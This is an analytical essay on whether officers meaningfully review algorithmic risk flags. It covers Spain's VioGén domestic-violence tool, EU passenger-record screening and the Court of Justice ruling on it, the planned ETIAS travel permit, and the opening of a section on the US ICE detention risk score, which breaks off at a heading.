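# Human review of algorithmic risk flags in security screening: when officers decide and when they rubber-stamp

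## What a human check on a risk flag is meant to do, and how to tell whether it does

Border agencies, immigration authorities and police forces use software to sort people, bags and case files by risk. The software applies a list of rules or a statistical formula to the agency's records on a traveller, detainee or suspect. When the result passes a set limit, the software produces a flag, which marks the person for further attention. Agencies usually promise that an officer will look at each flag before anything happens to the person.

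The officer who checks a flag, the reviewer, is there mainly because flags are often wrong. A flag on somebody who does not pose the risk in question is a false positive, and the reviewer should catch it before that person misses a flight, is searched or is detained. Review also has a legal purpose, because European data protection law restricts solely automated decisions, which are those that have serious effects and involve no meaningful human participation. Both purposes depend on discretion, the reviewer's real power to reach a different outcome, including one the system did not offer. Reviewers override a recommendation when they depart from it, and rubber-stamp it when they approve it without any assessment that could have changed the result. In an agency's records, rubber-stamping can look the same as careful agreement.

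### From a police interview to a risk level

Spanish police use VioGén to estimate how likely a man is to attack his current or former partner again. It has run since 2007 everywhere in Spain except Catalonia and the Basque Country, and its designers have published enough about an earlier version for outsiders to trace how police get from data to action. The rating determines how much protection the woman gets, so people most fear a rating that is too low. For a traveller at a border, the danger is a rating that is too high, but the steps from data to action are much the same.

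A New York Times investigation, which The Star republished in 2024, reconstructed the case of Lobna Hemid, who went to the police near Madrid in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. An officer clicked through 35 questions on subjects such as weapons, money troubles and controlling behaviour. The information was already limited at this stage. Police noted in a report that Hemid was tired and wanted to get home, and neighbours who had heard her screams told the newspaper that police never interviewed them. The calculation leaves out anything the questions don't cover and reduces each answer to yes, no or "don't know".

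A formula then turns the answers into a number. Eticas, in *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), reconstructed the method from the designers' papers after the interior ministry did not take up its offer of an internal audit. Each indicator has a preset weight, and the software adds up the weights of the indicators present. Death threats, weapons, suicidal ideas in the aggressor and ten other indicators linked to homicide count for more. One woman may reach a given total through a weapon and a death threat, and another through many less serious problems, so the total doesn't show which indicators were present. An outsider cannot work backwards from it either. Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of VioGén, declined to disclose the exact formula for AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020).

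Thresholds then convert the total into a risk level. In the version that police used before 2019, a total of up to 9.353 meant negligible risk, up to 21.886 low, up to 34.715 medium, up to 45.284 high, and anything above that extreme. According to Eticas, the designers wanted few missed cases below the lowest threshold and most of the grave cases in the upper levels. They also wanted the size of each group to be in proportion to the resources available for protection, so "low risk" depends partly on how many police officers Spain has.

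The category doesn't show how close a case's total was to the cutoff. Totals of 9.4 and 21.8 are both "low", but 21.9 is "medium".

In VioGén, the officer who fills in the form also reviews the rating, and so knows more than the form contains. A border officer who receives a red or green label on a stranger lacks that extra knowledge, and someone who sees a VioGén rating later, such as a judge, may lack it too. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" rating and her husband's lack of a criminal record, and about a month later her husband stabbed her to death.

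The last step is to act on the rating. Hemid's rating was low, the police accepted it, and she went home with no further protection. A few days later she won a restraining order, which her husband largely ignored. Everyone who later dealt with her case treated the answers from one night at a police station as settled fact. When her brother-in-law asked her public lawyer for help, he heard that the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Her husband killed her seven weeks after she had reported him.

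### When almost everyone is harmless

How much a reviewer has to correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the risk is among everyone screened. In security screening the base rate is usually tiny, so even a system that looks accurate can flag mostly harmless people. Suppose 1,000,000 travellers include 100 real threats, and a system catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It flags 90 threats and 9,999 harmless people (1% of 999,900), so fewer than 1% of its 10,089 flags are right.

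Now add a capable reviewer, who clears 80% of the false flags and wrongly clears 10% of the true ones.

| Stage | Real threats | Harmless travellers | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone screened | 100 | 999,900 | n/a |
| Flags from the software | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flags left after review | 81 | about 2,000 | 3.9% |

This review is worthwhile for harmless travellers because it cuts their chance of still being flagged after screening from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. But about 25 harmless people remain under suspicion for every real threat, which is a poor result, even with a good reviewer, if the next step is an arrest rather than a few questions. The review also lets nine threats that the software caught get through, in addition to the ten that it never flagged and that no reviewer sees.

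Reviewing the flags at ten minutes each takes about 1,680 hours, or 42 forty-hour weeks for one officer. Roughly 15 of those hours go to real threats. About one flag in 112 is a real threat, so an officer who cleared every flag without reading it would be right 99% of the time but would release all 90 threats. Hurrying is tempting because cutting each review to one minute would save about 1,500 hours, and the agency could still report that an officer had reviewed every flag.

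VioGén is a real case of the same arithmetic. Since 2019 it has run a second calculation, the H-scale, to identify men who may kill. Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues, at two universities in Valencia, start from the roughly 16 women a year who are killed by a partner or former partner after an earlier complaint. The scale catches about 80% of such cases, so it would mark around 13 of them, but it marks some 11,000 cases in all. If judges jailed every man in those cases, they would lock up 846 men for each killing prevented. The calculation compares a year of killings with an average month's caseload and gives only an order of magnitude, but that is enough to support the researchers' conclusion that a flag may justify extra police protection for a woman and still be far too weak to justify detaining a man. Judging a flag, or the review of it, therefore requires knowing what action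 follows from it.

### Four ways to lose the power to disagree

Reviewers let errors through for different reasons, and a cure for one does little for the others.

The best known is automation bias: the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it misses, when other evidence points the other way. The officer may have the file, the time and the authority, and still go along. What the agency loses is an independent check. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the mathematics for software security, where one program writes code and another looks for its flaws, and it carries over to flags without much change. Let *b* be the probability that the machine errs in a given case and *t* the probability that the reviewer misses the error. Across all cases, the share in which an error gets past both is

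E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

The first term is the product of the two average failure rates. The covariance measures how far the machine and the reviewer fail in the same cases. If each fails in 10% of cases and the failures are unrelated, both fail in 1% of cases. If they fail in exactly the same cases, both fail in 10%, and the reviewer has contributed nothing. Ghanem notes that a person who reads the machine's result before forming a view is no longer independent of it. He proposes comparing how often the reviewer misses the machine's own errors with how often the reviewer misses errors that somebody else has seeded. A ratio well above one means that the machine and the reviewer share blind spots.

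The obvious precaution is to have officers state their own decision before they see the algorithm's flag. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher on how AI influences human decisions, told the New York Times that people should "say what their decision is before seeing what the AI thinks". Martínez Cristóbal, of the Universidad Rey Juan Carlos, goes further and calls for a "reserve of humanity" in public decisions, arguing that algorithmic efficiency weakens officials' capacity to decide. This legal argument concerns where such systems lead and does not establish how often a given officer defers.

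Many reviewers would disagree with a flag if they had the time or the information. A Spanish police union told the New York Times that in some places one officer works with more than 100 victims, and a commander in Seville counted about 20 new cases a day. Eticas cites research from 2020 in which officers relied more on the automated rating as the pandemic added to their workload. Overwork and automation bias are hard to tell apart from outside because both lead officers to agree with the rating, but they need different remedies. Warning officers about automation bias doesn't help if they have only four minutes and a coloured label with which to assess a case.

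Disagreeing with the algorithm can also make more trouble for the reviewer than agreeing. In VioGén each level brings compulsory police measures, so an officer who raises a rating commits colleagues to more work, including round-the-clock protection at the "extreme" level. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the current rulebook, requires an officer whose unit cannot supply the measures to notify superiors and record the problem in the system. An officer who accepts a low rating avoids this trouble, and if the rating proves wrong, any liability comes later and falls on the state. Escarraman's family won a judgment against the Spanish state in 2020, four years after her death. At a border the pressure probably runs the other way, because an officer who clears a flagged traveller takes responsibility for whatever that traveller does next, while the harm from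 upholding a false flag falls on the traveller.

Finally, the procedure may give the officer no way to reject a flag. In VioGén, officers can raise the risk rating but cannot lower it. Eticas reported this rule in the older version, and the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad has kept it. Its protocol describes the officer as taking the final decision "in agreement or disagreement" with the system, but the operative clauses allow only increases, in both first assessments and follow-ups. An officer who raises the rating must also rely on signs that the form's indicators do not capture.

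There is a good reason for letting VioGén officers raise a woman's risk rating but not lower it. The rule stops a sceptical officer from playing down her danger, and a rating that is too high mostly takes up police time. But it also means that human review can correct only ratings that are too low. If the same rule applied to travellers, so that officers could add suspicion but never remove it, review would not protect people who were wrongly flagged, however conscientious the officers were.

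### Reading an override rate

Agencies and critics tend to judge human review by the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers depart from. On its own, a low rate doesn't prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping, nor does a high rate prove that they are reviewing vigorously.

Suppose that reviewers override 5% of outputs. If 95% of the outputs are right, and the overrides fall precisely on the other 5%, the review is perfect. If 99% of the outputs are wrong, the same 5% leaves at least 94 wrong results in every hundred. Knowing the system's error rate is still not enough, because the overrides may themselves be mistakes. Where each case has only two possible answers, let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *o* the override rate and *c* the share of overrides that are correct. Each correct override removes an error and each mistaken one adds an error, so the share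 of wrong results after review is

*e* + *o*(1 − 2*c*).

If *e* and *o* are both 5%, the share of wrong results after review can be anywhere from 0 (every override correct) to 10% (every override mistaken). If half the overrides are correct, the officers have changed one case in twenty without reducing the error rate. In the traveller example, the reviewer overrides 79% of flags, nearly always correctly, and the share of wrong results falls from 99% to 20%. The formula counts all errors equally, although no agency would treat a delayed holiday as being as serious as a missed bomb. It still shows why an outsider should ask for the system's error rate and the outcomes of the cases in which reviewers disagreed with the system. An agency can estimate both by adding test cases with known answers to reviewers' normal work without telling them which cases are tests.

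A widely cited figure for VioGén is that police keep its automatic rating about 95% of the time. Spanish officials gave this figure to the New York Times in 2024. Eticas and the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* both trace it to a 2014 study. If the officials were repeating that study, the figure describes officers who used a form the ministry has since replaced.

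The 95% figure may mean that officers are delegating their judgement to the system, as Eticas interprets it, but there are other possible explanations. Officers fill in the form, so their answers already reflect some professional judgement before any rating appears, and those who agree with the rating may be agreeing with their own reading of the case. Others may accept a rating they think is too low because a higher one would commit staff the unit does not have. The one-way rule also distorts the figure, because officers who think a rating is too high cannot record their disagreement and are counted as agreeing.

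The error rate, the other half of the comparison, is just as hard to establish. AlgorithmWatch reports that a 2017 study by López Ossorio's own team found an "area under the curve" between 0.658 and 0.8 for VioGén. This is the probability that the formula gives a randomly chosen case with a repeat attack a higher score than a randomly chosen case without one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The formula does better than chance but is far from certain. According to the ministry, about 14% of women rated "low" risk report further harm. Those ratings were not necessarily wrong, because some members of a low-risk group will come to harm. There is therefore no simple count of errors to compare with the 5% override rate.

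Women in VioGén's upper risk levels were considerably more likely to be killed than women in the lower ones, even though the lower levels accounted for more of the deaths. The New York Times went through judicial reports published between 2010 and 2022 and found risk ratings for 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. Of these, 55 had a rating of negligible or low. That figure has damaged VioGén's reputation more than any other, but most women in the system had those ratings. The tables in the Eticas audit put between 87% and 94% of active cases in the bottom two levels in every year from 2015 to 2021, so about nine tenths of the cases produced 56% of the killings. Martínez Garay and colleagues found the same pattern for 2013 to 2015, when 0.01% of cases at the lowest level ended in a killing, compared with 0.32% at the highest level for which they give a figure.

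The interior ministry objected that some of the killings came more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner from the man police had assessed. Another difficulty is that high ratings bring protection. If patrols and shelters work, they prevent deaths among women with high ratings, so the women who die will come disproportionately from the lower levels even if every rating was sensible when it was made.

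The 55 cases may still include many in which a careful officer would have seen the danger, and Hemid's looks like one of them. But the count covers only cases that ended in death, and it doesn't record what the officer knew, whether the officer considered raising the level, or what happened to women whose level an officer did raise. A fair test would compare cases in which officers raised the level with similar cases in which they didn't, or give old files to assessors who cannot see the rating. Juan José Medina, a criminologist at the University of Seville, told the BBC that nobody has systematically studied how police and courts use the tool.

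### VioGén since the 95% figure

The system has changed a good deal since 2014. The H-scale, introduced in 2019, can automatically raise a rating when it detects a risk of killing. López Ossorio told AlgorithmWatch that the number of high-risk cases almost doubled with the new form. Software now makes some of the corrections that officers used to make, so a new count of overrides might be lower than the old one even if officers have not become more deferential.

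A new platform, VioGén-2, followed in October 2024, according to Spain's Ministerio de Política Territorial y Memoria Democrática (2025). It brought new indicators and recalibrated formulas. Its protocol took effect on 30 June 2025 and abolished the "negligible" risk level, leaving low, medium, high and extreme. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad explains that the old label did not fit cases in which serious attacks followed. The protocol also rules out machine learning, so the criteria and cut-offs do not change as the system runs. Police must reassess an extreme-risk case within 72 hours, a high-risk case within seven days and a medium-risk case within 30 days. They must reassess a low-risk case within 60 days if court measures are in force and within 90 days if not. An official statistics sheet from May 2026, *Estadísticas del Sistema VioGén* (2026), confirms that the four levels and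 their compulsory measures remain in use.

The caseload has kept growing. Baena (2026), in *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas*, counted 111,166 cases that were active or under the special monitoring that now precedes closure. López Quiroga (2026), in *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*, reported that Madrid's regional government asked for an urgent review of the algorithms in October 2026 because only 1% of active cases stood at high or extreme risk. The share was similarly small in 2021, at 0.85%. A small share does not prove under-rating, just as 95% agreement does not prove rubber-stamping. The ministry is nevertheless revising the form. Borraz (2026), in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén*, reported on 3 December that it was preparing another protocol, with risk factors drawn from dozens of killings and attempted killings.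 The next government will have to put that protocol into practice.

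## European air passenger records and the planned ETIAS travel permit

Officers who review flags on air passengers usually start with only a booking, whereas VioGén officers have at least spoken to the woman whose risk they rate. When someone reserves a flight, the airline creates a passenger name record (PNR), which may include the itinerary, contact details, travel agent, payment method, seat and baggage. Passengers supply these details themselves and nobody verifies them. The PNR Directive, an EU law of 2016, requires airlines to send the records to a Passenger Information Unit in each member state, which searches them for terrorists and serious criminals, normally before the flight leaves.

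The EU also plans to screen visitors who don't need a visa through an online travel permit called ETIAS. Like the PNR system, ETIAS will combine database searches with profiling. It has not started, so any evidence of how officers treat flags on strangers at Europe's borders has to come from PNR.

### Two kinds of match

The units run two checks on the bookings. The database check looks for people under a police alert and for objects under alert, such as stolen passports. The pattern check compares the booking with preset criteria, which are combinations of features that investigators associate with a type of crime. Only the pattern check can pick out somebody the police don't already know about. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2020), which reviewed the directive's first two years, gives examples of these features from national authorities, including a travel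 agency that traffickers are known to use, a route both longer and more expensive than a tourist or business traveller would choose, and luggage that doesn't suit the length of the stay.

The directive requires staff to review every match by non-automated means before the unit passes it to the police, customs or another authority. For a database match on a person, the reviewer mainly has to establish whether the passenger is the person in the database. *Passenger data at German police* (2021) attributes the German software's many mistaken matches to similar names and to bookings that often lack a date of birth. The reviewer can often resolve the question by comparing the booking with the police entry.

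A pattern match is harder to judge, because a passenger who did use the flagged travel agency or take the roundabout route may still be innocent. Suppose a woman flies a long way round with one small bag for a three-week stay. She might be carrying drugs, or she might be stopping to see a friend on the way to her parents' house, where she keeps clothes. The officer can't tell which from the booking.

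One of the Commission's case studies illustrates a useful review of a pattern match. A passenger was flagged under preset criteria as possibly heading for a terrorist training camp. Analysts then added information that the flag did not contain by going through the passenger's travel history, where they found many earlier trips to the same place and attempts to hide the final destination. The authorities later confirmed the passenger's involvement in a violent extremist organisation. However, national authorities chose this example because it went well, and they did not report how many people matched the same criteria and turned out to be harmless.

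Comparing identities also can't catch a mistake in the police database. If a traveller reports a passport lost, finds it and flies with it while the alert is still in place, the reviewer will correctly confirm the match, and the traveller will have trouble at the airport.

### How many flags survive review

According to the European Commission, automated processing flagged 0.59% of all passengers whose data the units collected in 2019, and the units passed on 0.11% to the authorities after review. The shares for 2018 were 0.25% and 0.04%. Reviewers therefore discarded more than 80% of the flags in 2019, which shows that they did not simply approve every flag.

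The Commission concluded that PNR systems "deliver targeted results". The figures support the narrower point that few travellers come to the authorities' notice. They don't show how many of the 1,100 or the 4,800 posed any risk, so those few could still be the wrong people.

Germany has published newer numbers, mostly in government replies to questions from members of its parliament, the Bundestag. *Passenger data at German police* covers 2019 and 2020, and a later Bundestag paper covers 2022. The Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) gives the figures for 2024, and its *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026) gives those for 2025.

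| Year | Matches from the software | Left after review | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 111,588 | 1,960 | 1.8% |
| 2020 | 78,179 | 5,347 | 6.8% |
| 2022 | 441,608 | 87,845 | 19.9% |
| 2024 | 214,240 | 89,982 | 42.0% |
| 2025 | 247,042 | 100,406 | 40.6% |

These figures are not good evidence that German officers have become much less critical, partly because the government has changed what it counts. The totals up to 2022 are individual technical hits, whereas those for 2024 and 2025 are cases, and one case can combine several hits on the same passenger and flight. The low figures left after review in 2019 and 2020 appear to count only people who then became the target of police measures. Better data could also raise the share left after review, because reviewers would have fewer namesakes to discard if more bookings included a date of birth.

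The 2025 figures are also weak evidence of how officers treat pattern matches. Only 4,615 of the 247,042 cases, or 1.9%, came from patterns, and the government gives a single total for all cases confirmed on review. That total would be the same if officers rejected every pattern case and confirmed 41.4% of the database cases, or if they confirmed every pattern case and 39.5% of the database cases. The fall from matches to referrals is therefore good evidence that officers check identities, but almost no evidence about how they judge suspicion.

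About three quarters of the referrals in 2025, 76,204 of them, arose from alerts on objects, and the government has no evaluation of what happened next. It does report results for alerts on people. Police and customs officers met the right passenger and took action in 12,819 cases, as follows:

- 5,408 open checks
- 2,848 inquiries into the person's whereabouts
- 2,549 covert checks or observations
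- 1,556 measures on the basis of arrest alerts
- 458 refusals of entry

Subtracting the object alerts from all referrals leaves about 24,200, so roughly half of these led to recorded action. The subtraction is approximate because officers may pass on up to five hits in one case. The other referrals were not all errors, because some passengers book and never board, and the list of measures covers only alerts on people, so it omits any action that followed a pattern match.

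Time doesn't appear to be the main obstacle in Germany. The unit, part of the Federal Criminal Police Office, had 100 staff in June 2026. If all of them reviewed matches, each would handle about 2,470 cases a year, or 11 per working day. Reviewers' actual load must be heavier, since staff also answered thousands of requests to search stored records, but even 25 cases a day would leave nearly 20 minutes for each. That is enough to tell two people with the same name apart, but it may not be enough to judge an odd itinerary, depending on what else the officer can look up.

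### What the Court of Justice required of reviewers

A Belgian human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's PNR law, and the country's Constitutional Court asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether the PNR directive was valid. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the Court of Justice upheld the directive but read it narrowly, adding conditions that do not appear in its text.

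The judges knew that most matches were wrong. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, quotes them as calling the number of false positives "fairly substantial" and saying that the system's appropriateness "essentially depends" on human review working properly. Much of the legal case for screening every passenger therefore depends on the officers who review the results.

Kuşkonmaz (2026) describes the conditions in *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement*. People must set the criteria in advance, so a unit may not use a self-learning system that develops its own. The judges objected that such a system is opaque, and that a passenger who cannot find out why the software flagged them cannot effectively challenge the result in court. The criteria must take account of circumstances that point towards innocence as well as guilt. They may not discriminate directly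 or indirectly, so a unit may not use a neutral-looking criterion that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage.

This last condition mattered in practice because two years earlier the European Commission had found that four member states had not correctly adopted the directive's ban on discriminatory criteria. Five states' laws also lacked the requirement that authorities receiving the matches not discriminate.

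The main change for reviewers is that a unit may pass on the result of an automated analysis only if the review gives it reasonable suspicion that the person is involved in terrorism or serious crime. Confirming that a booking fits the pattern is not enough. In the example of the woman with one small bag, the officer would have to discard the flag unless there was some further reason to suspect her. Each state must give its officers clear and precise rules, with objective criteria, for making that judgement and for spotting discriminatory results.

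Units must also keep records of their reviews for self-monitoring and for inspection by the national supervisory authority. Verfassungsblog adds that the authority and the unit's own data protection officer must have access to the criteria. An inspector who has both the criteria and the reviewing officer's reasons can see whether that officer did more than repeat the criteria.

Passengers get less information than inspectors do. The authorities must enable a person to understand how the criteria and the program led to the decision, but they need not disclose the criteria. If the person goes to court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and how the program applies them, except where state security is at stake. This compromise is workable for people who know there is a decision to contest, but a traveller whom an officer takes aside for questions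 may never learn that a PNR match was the reason. The 2,549 people under covert checks or observation in Germany in 2025 were not supposed to know about them.

The ruling also leaves open how many false positives are too many. The judges called the number substantial but accepted the system. They told units to keep revising the criteria to reduce it, but set no maximum error rate and no test that a review procedure must pass. A single maximum rate would have been hard to defend, since a match may lead to anything from a question to an arrest. Without any benchmark, however, a supervisory authority can confirm that an officer reviewed a match and recorded reasons, but has no agreed way to decide whether the reviews as a whole are failing. Governments could narrow this gap at little expense by publishing the results for pattern matches separately.

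### How governments have responded

Governments have argued most about flights within the EU. The Court allowed a state to process data from all such flights only when it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable, and then only for a limited time and subject to review by a court or an independent body. Otherwise the state must select particular routes, travel patterns or airports. Kuşkonmaz reports that in Council discussions most states described this selection as technically and organisationally difficult. Austria rejected a proposal to use Europol's regular report on terrorism as the common measure of the threat, while Belgium wanted a new law. According to Agence Europe's *Application of PNR Directive to intra-EU flights*, the Council presidency saw "strong operational reasons" for continuing to apply the directive to these flights.

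Germany processed passenger records from 631,768 flights within the EU in 2025, up from about 540,000 in 2024. At the end of 2025 it covered every route into the country from elsewhere in the EU, and 235 routes out. The government says it chooses the flights by risk assessment. Selecting every incoming route is hard to reconcile with the Court's wording unless the government relies on a terrorist threat, and it mentions none in its reply to parliament. The extra flights give reviewers more matches to check, most of them on people who were never the target.

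There are signs of compliance elsewhere. In October 2025 Germany had 83 patterns in use: 53 for the Federal Police, 27 for customs and three for the Federal Criminal Police Office. Only one dated from before the ruling, and 17 had run for more than a year. This turnover is consistent with officials revising their criteria as the judges asked, although the dates don't show why a pattern ended or how many innocent people it flagged. German judges also approved 4,247 searches of stored passenger data in 2024, which fits the Court's requirement that an independent body authorise such searches beforehand.

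Progress on common standards is slower. Kuşkonmaz reports that member states are reluctant to share their risk assessments, for administrative and national security reasons, so a pattern that one country has dropped as useless may survive in another. Several further cases on the directive were still before the Court when she wrote. Statewatch's *EU member states want to expand police surveillance of travel* reports that governments have set up a working group to consider new legal proposals, and are looking at other forms of transport, sea travel in particular, and at using the data for immigration control. The 2022 ruling forbids the use of PNR data to improve border controls, so using it for immigration control would probably need a separate legal basis and might bring another challenge.

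### One ETIAS application, step by step

Immigration control is one of the main purposes of ETIAS, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System. People who can visit most of Europe without a visa currently need only a valid passport at the border. Once ETIAS starts, they will have to apply online for a permit before they travel.

The EU had planned to launch ETIAS in late 2026, but in August it postponed the launch indefinitely (Euronews, *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely*, 2026). Corry (2026), in *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*, attributed the delay to technical failures in the Entry/Exit System, the EU's new electronic register of border crossings, and expected the agency that runs both systems to discuss a revised plan in September. By mid-October there was still no launch date and the application portal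 remained closed, according to Corry (2026), in *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*. No officer has yet decided a real application, so there are no override rates, error rates or appeals to examine. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240* (2018) does, however, set out the rules.

An imaginary applicant, a kitchen worker aged 24, wants to visit a cousin in Lisbon. She enters her identity and passport details, home address, level of education, type of job and the country where she will first stay. She also answers questions about serious criminal convictions, stays in conflict zones and past orders to leave a country.

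The software compares her answers with European police, border and migration databases and with data from Europol and Interpol. It also checks a watchlist of people the authorities link to terrorism or other serious crime. Finally, it applies the screening rules. If nothing matches, she receives her permit automatically and no officer sees the application.

Article 33 of the regulation defines the screening rules as an algorithm that profiles applicants by comparing their files with "specific risk indicators". Each indicator combines characteristics from a short list: age range, sex, nationality, country and city of residence, level of education and occupation. The indicators are meant to identify security, illegal immigration or high epidemic risks. A Central Unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, will write them using evidence such as statistics on overstays and past refusals, and information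 from member states. Suppose that one indicator covers kitchen workers aged 18 to 30 from the applicant's home city, and that her file matches it.

The Central Unit first has up to 12 hours to verify that the data match. If the software has matched an applicant to a wanted person of the same name, staff can delete the false hit, and the applicant gets the permit unless something else matches. This works much like the review of a PNR database match. The check does little for the kitchen worker, because she really is 24, works in a kitchen and lives in that city. Unless there is a clerical mistake, the Central Unit can only confirm the hit and send her file to the Portuguese National Unit.

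Article 26 gives the officer in the National Unit access to the application, any linked applications and the hits. If a hit comes from a database entry or the watchlist, the Central Unit also names the member state that supplied the data, or Europol, so the officer knows whom to ask. A hit on a screening rule has no such source, because it is based on a statistic or an assessment about people who resemble the applicant rather than an entry about her. Article 26 does not require anyone to tell the officer how strong that evidence is, for example how many earlier visitors with the same characteristics overstayed.

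The officer's discretion depends on what caused the hit.

| Cause of the hit | What the National Unit must do |
|---|---|
| The Schengen police database lists the passport as lost, stolen or invalid, or contains an order to refuse the person entry | Refuse the permit |
| Another database match | Assess the security or illegal immigration risk, then decide |
| A "yes" to one of the background questions | Assess the security or illegal immigration risk, then decide |
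| The watchlist | Assess the security risk, then decide |
| A screening rule | Assess the security, illegal immigration and epidemic risks individually, and never decide automatically on the hit |

In the top row, the officer cannot overrule the match once the Central Unit has confirmed it. If the entry is wrong, the applicant has to get the country that made it to correct it. The officer has the most discretion when a screening rule produces the flag, at least under the formal rules.

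### Assessing a person with the data that flagged her

To judge the kitchen worker individually, the officer needs information that distinguishes her from other young kitchen workers in her city. The application contains little of this because it has no questions about her savings, her return ticket or any children staying behind. Her age, address, education and job are the facts that produced the hit, so an officer who only rereads the file will find the indicator confirmed. The regulation allows the National Unit to request more information or documents and, in exceptional cases, to interview the applicant. Whether the assessment is individual will depend largely on how often officers use these powers, and each request adds work to a process that should normally end within 96 hours of the application.

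Officers would also learn from only one kind of mistake. The Entry/Exit System should record when somebody they approved overstays, but if they refuse somebody who would have gone home on time, nothing shows that the refusal was wrong, because that person never travels. An officer who sees only the bad approvals has reason to become more cautious each year.

Refusals may then appear to justify the rule that caused them, because Article 33 allows the authorities to define risks partly from abnormal refusal rates. Suppose that 2% of applicants in each of two groups would overstay, but a screening rule covers only group A. Officers refuse 10% of group A because of the rule, and 1% of group B for other reasons. A year later, group A's refusal rate is ten times group B's, although both groups were equally likely to overstay. The overstay figures could expose the mistake, because travellers admitted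 from both groups would overstay at similar rates if the refusals had not singled out likely overstayers. This depends on the Central Unit giving those figures more weight than the refusals, and on an accurate Entry/Exit System, whose failures caused the delay.

The regulation contains some serious safeguards against the risk that review becomes a formality. It explicitly bans automatic decisions. It also requires the officer to record the result of the assessment and the reasons for the decision, whether the permit is issued or refused. Rejecting the flag therefore involves the same paperwork as accepting it, which removes one of the temptations that VioGén officers face. The system will log the date and time of each operation, the databases consulted and the name of the person who made the assessment.

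An inspector could take 200 refusals from such records that began with a screening rule and count how many of the written reasons mention anything beyond the applicant's age, job and address. The times would show whether officers typically spent half an hour on a file or two minutes, and the names would show whether one officer refuses nearly everyone a colleague would admit. German PNR statistics don't allow any of these checks. Still, officers can learn to write reasons in standard phrases, and the records will protect applicants only if someone with authority reads them and acts on what they show.

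Article 33 also requires the rules to be targeted and proportionate. They may not rest solely on sex or age, and they may not use information that reveals characteristics such as race, ethnic origin, religion or political opinions. An independent board will advise on fundamental rights. However, the permitted characteristics include nationality and city of residence, which together can be a fairly good proxy for ethnic origin. The rules could also be unfair to groups that discrimination law doesn't recognise, such as young kitchen workers from one city. Kuşkonmaz points to an article on ETIAS by Derave, Genicot and Hetmanska, who develop the idea of "associative discrimination" to cover algorithmic harms that fall outside existing legal categories.

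It is unclear how much *Ligue des droits humains* would help an ETIAS applicant. The judges were interpreting the PNR Directive, but their reasoning about opaque systems and effective remedies rests on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which also binds Frontex and the National Units. That reasoning probably applies to ETIAS too, so a self-learning screening rule would be vulnerable to challenge. The threshold for action is harder to apply. A PNR officer must have reasonable suspicion of involvement in serious crime, whereas an ETIAS officer assesses the "risk" that a visitor will stay too long. Almost any young traveller with a low income presents some such risk, so an officer who wants to agree with the flag can usually find a reason.

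### Appealing from abroad

If the Portuguese unit refuses the kitchen worker's application, it must tell her the ground for refusal and how to appeal. The regulation lists the possible grounds, and hers would be that she poses an illegal immigration risk, which is the assessment's conclusion rather than the evidence for it. She could spend her appeal proving that she has a job to return to, without knowing that the flag came from a combination of her age, occupation and city.

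A refused applicant can ask for access to her file under data protection law, subject to its exceptions, and the file should contain the officer's written reasons. If the courts apply the standard from the PNR ruling, the judge should also be able to examine the screening rule. By comparing the reasons with the rule, the judge could find that the officer made no assessment beyond the rule and annul the refusal, because Article 26 requires an individual assessment. For an applicant who reaches court, the duty to record reasons may be the most valuable protection in the regulation.

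Few refused applicants are likely to get as far as an appeal. They must appeal in the country that refused the permit, under its law, so they need advice on a foreign legal system, probably in a foreign language, while barred from travelling there. Courts in some countries may also examine the decision more closely than courts in others. A lawyer will often cost more than the trip, and the wedding or conference that prompted the application may be over before a judge reads the file.

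Applying again is cheaper than appealing. An earlier refusal does not automatically lead to another, but the same rule will match the applicant again unless one of them changes, and the next officer can see the earlier application. Many people will go somewhere else instead. Once ETIAS starts, a low number of appeals will therefore be poor evidence that officers are refusing the right people.

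## The US immigration detention risk score

Officers in the United States have worked with a risk score on immigrants since 2012, while no officer has yet decided an ETIAS application. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people who are in the country unlawfully, uses software called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) to recommend whether to detain someone during their deportation case. An ICE supervisor makes the final decision.

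The scoring rules are public because Evans and Koulish sued the government under freedom of information law and published them in *Manipulating Risk* (2020). Their files cover several rewrites of the rules, and researchers also have records of more than a million decisions. Together, these show that when ICE staff disagreed with the software, the agency mostly changed the software.

Immigration detention is civil, so its lawful purpose is to stop people from absconding or harming others, not to punish them. Congress has made detention mandatory for some people, including those with certain convictions and many recent arrivals in fast-track deportation. ICE may release the rest, sometimes on bond, which is money held to secure their return. The agency developed the RCA after a critical review of detention in 2009, and officials promised that decisions would be more uniform and more closely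 tied to risk. Many advocates hoped that ICE would detain fewer people.

### From an arrest to a recommendation

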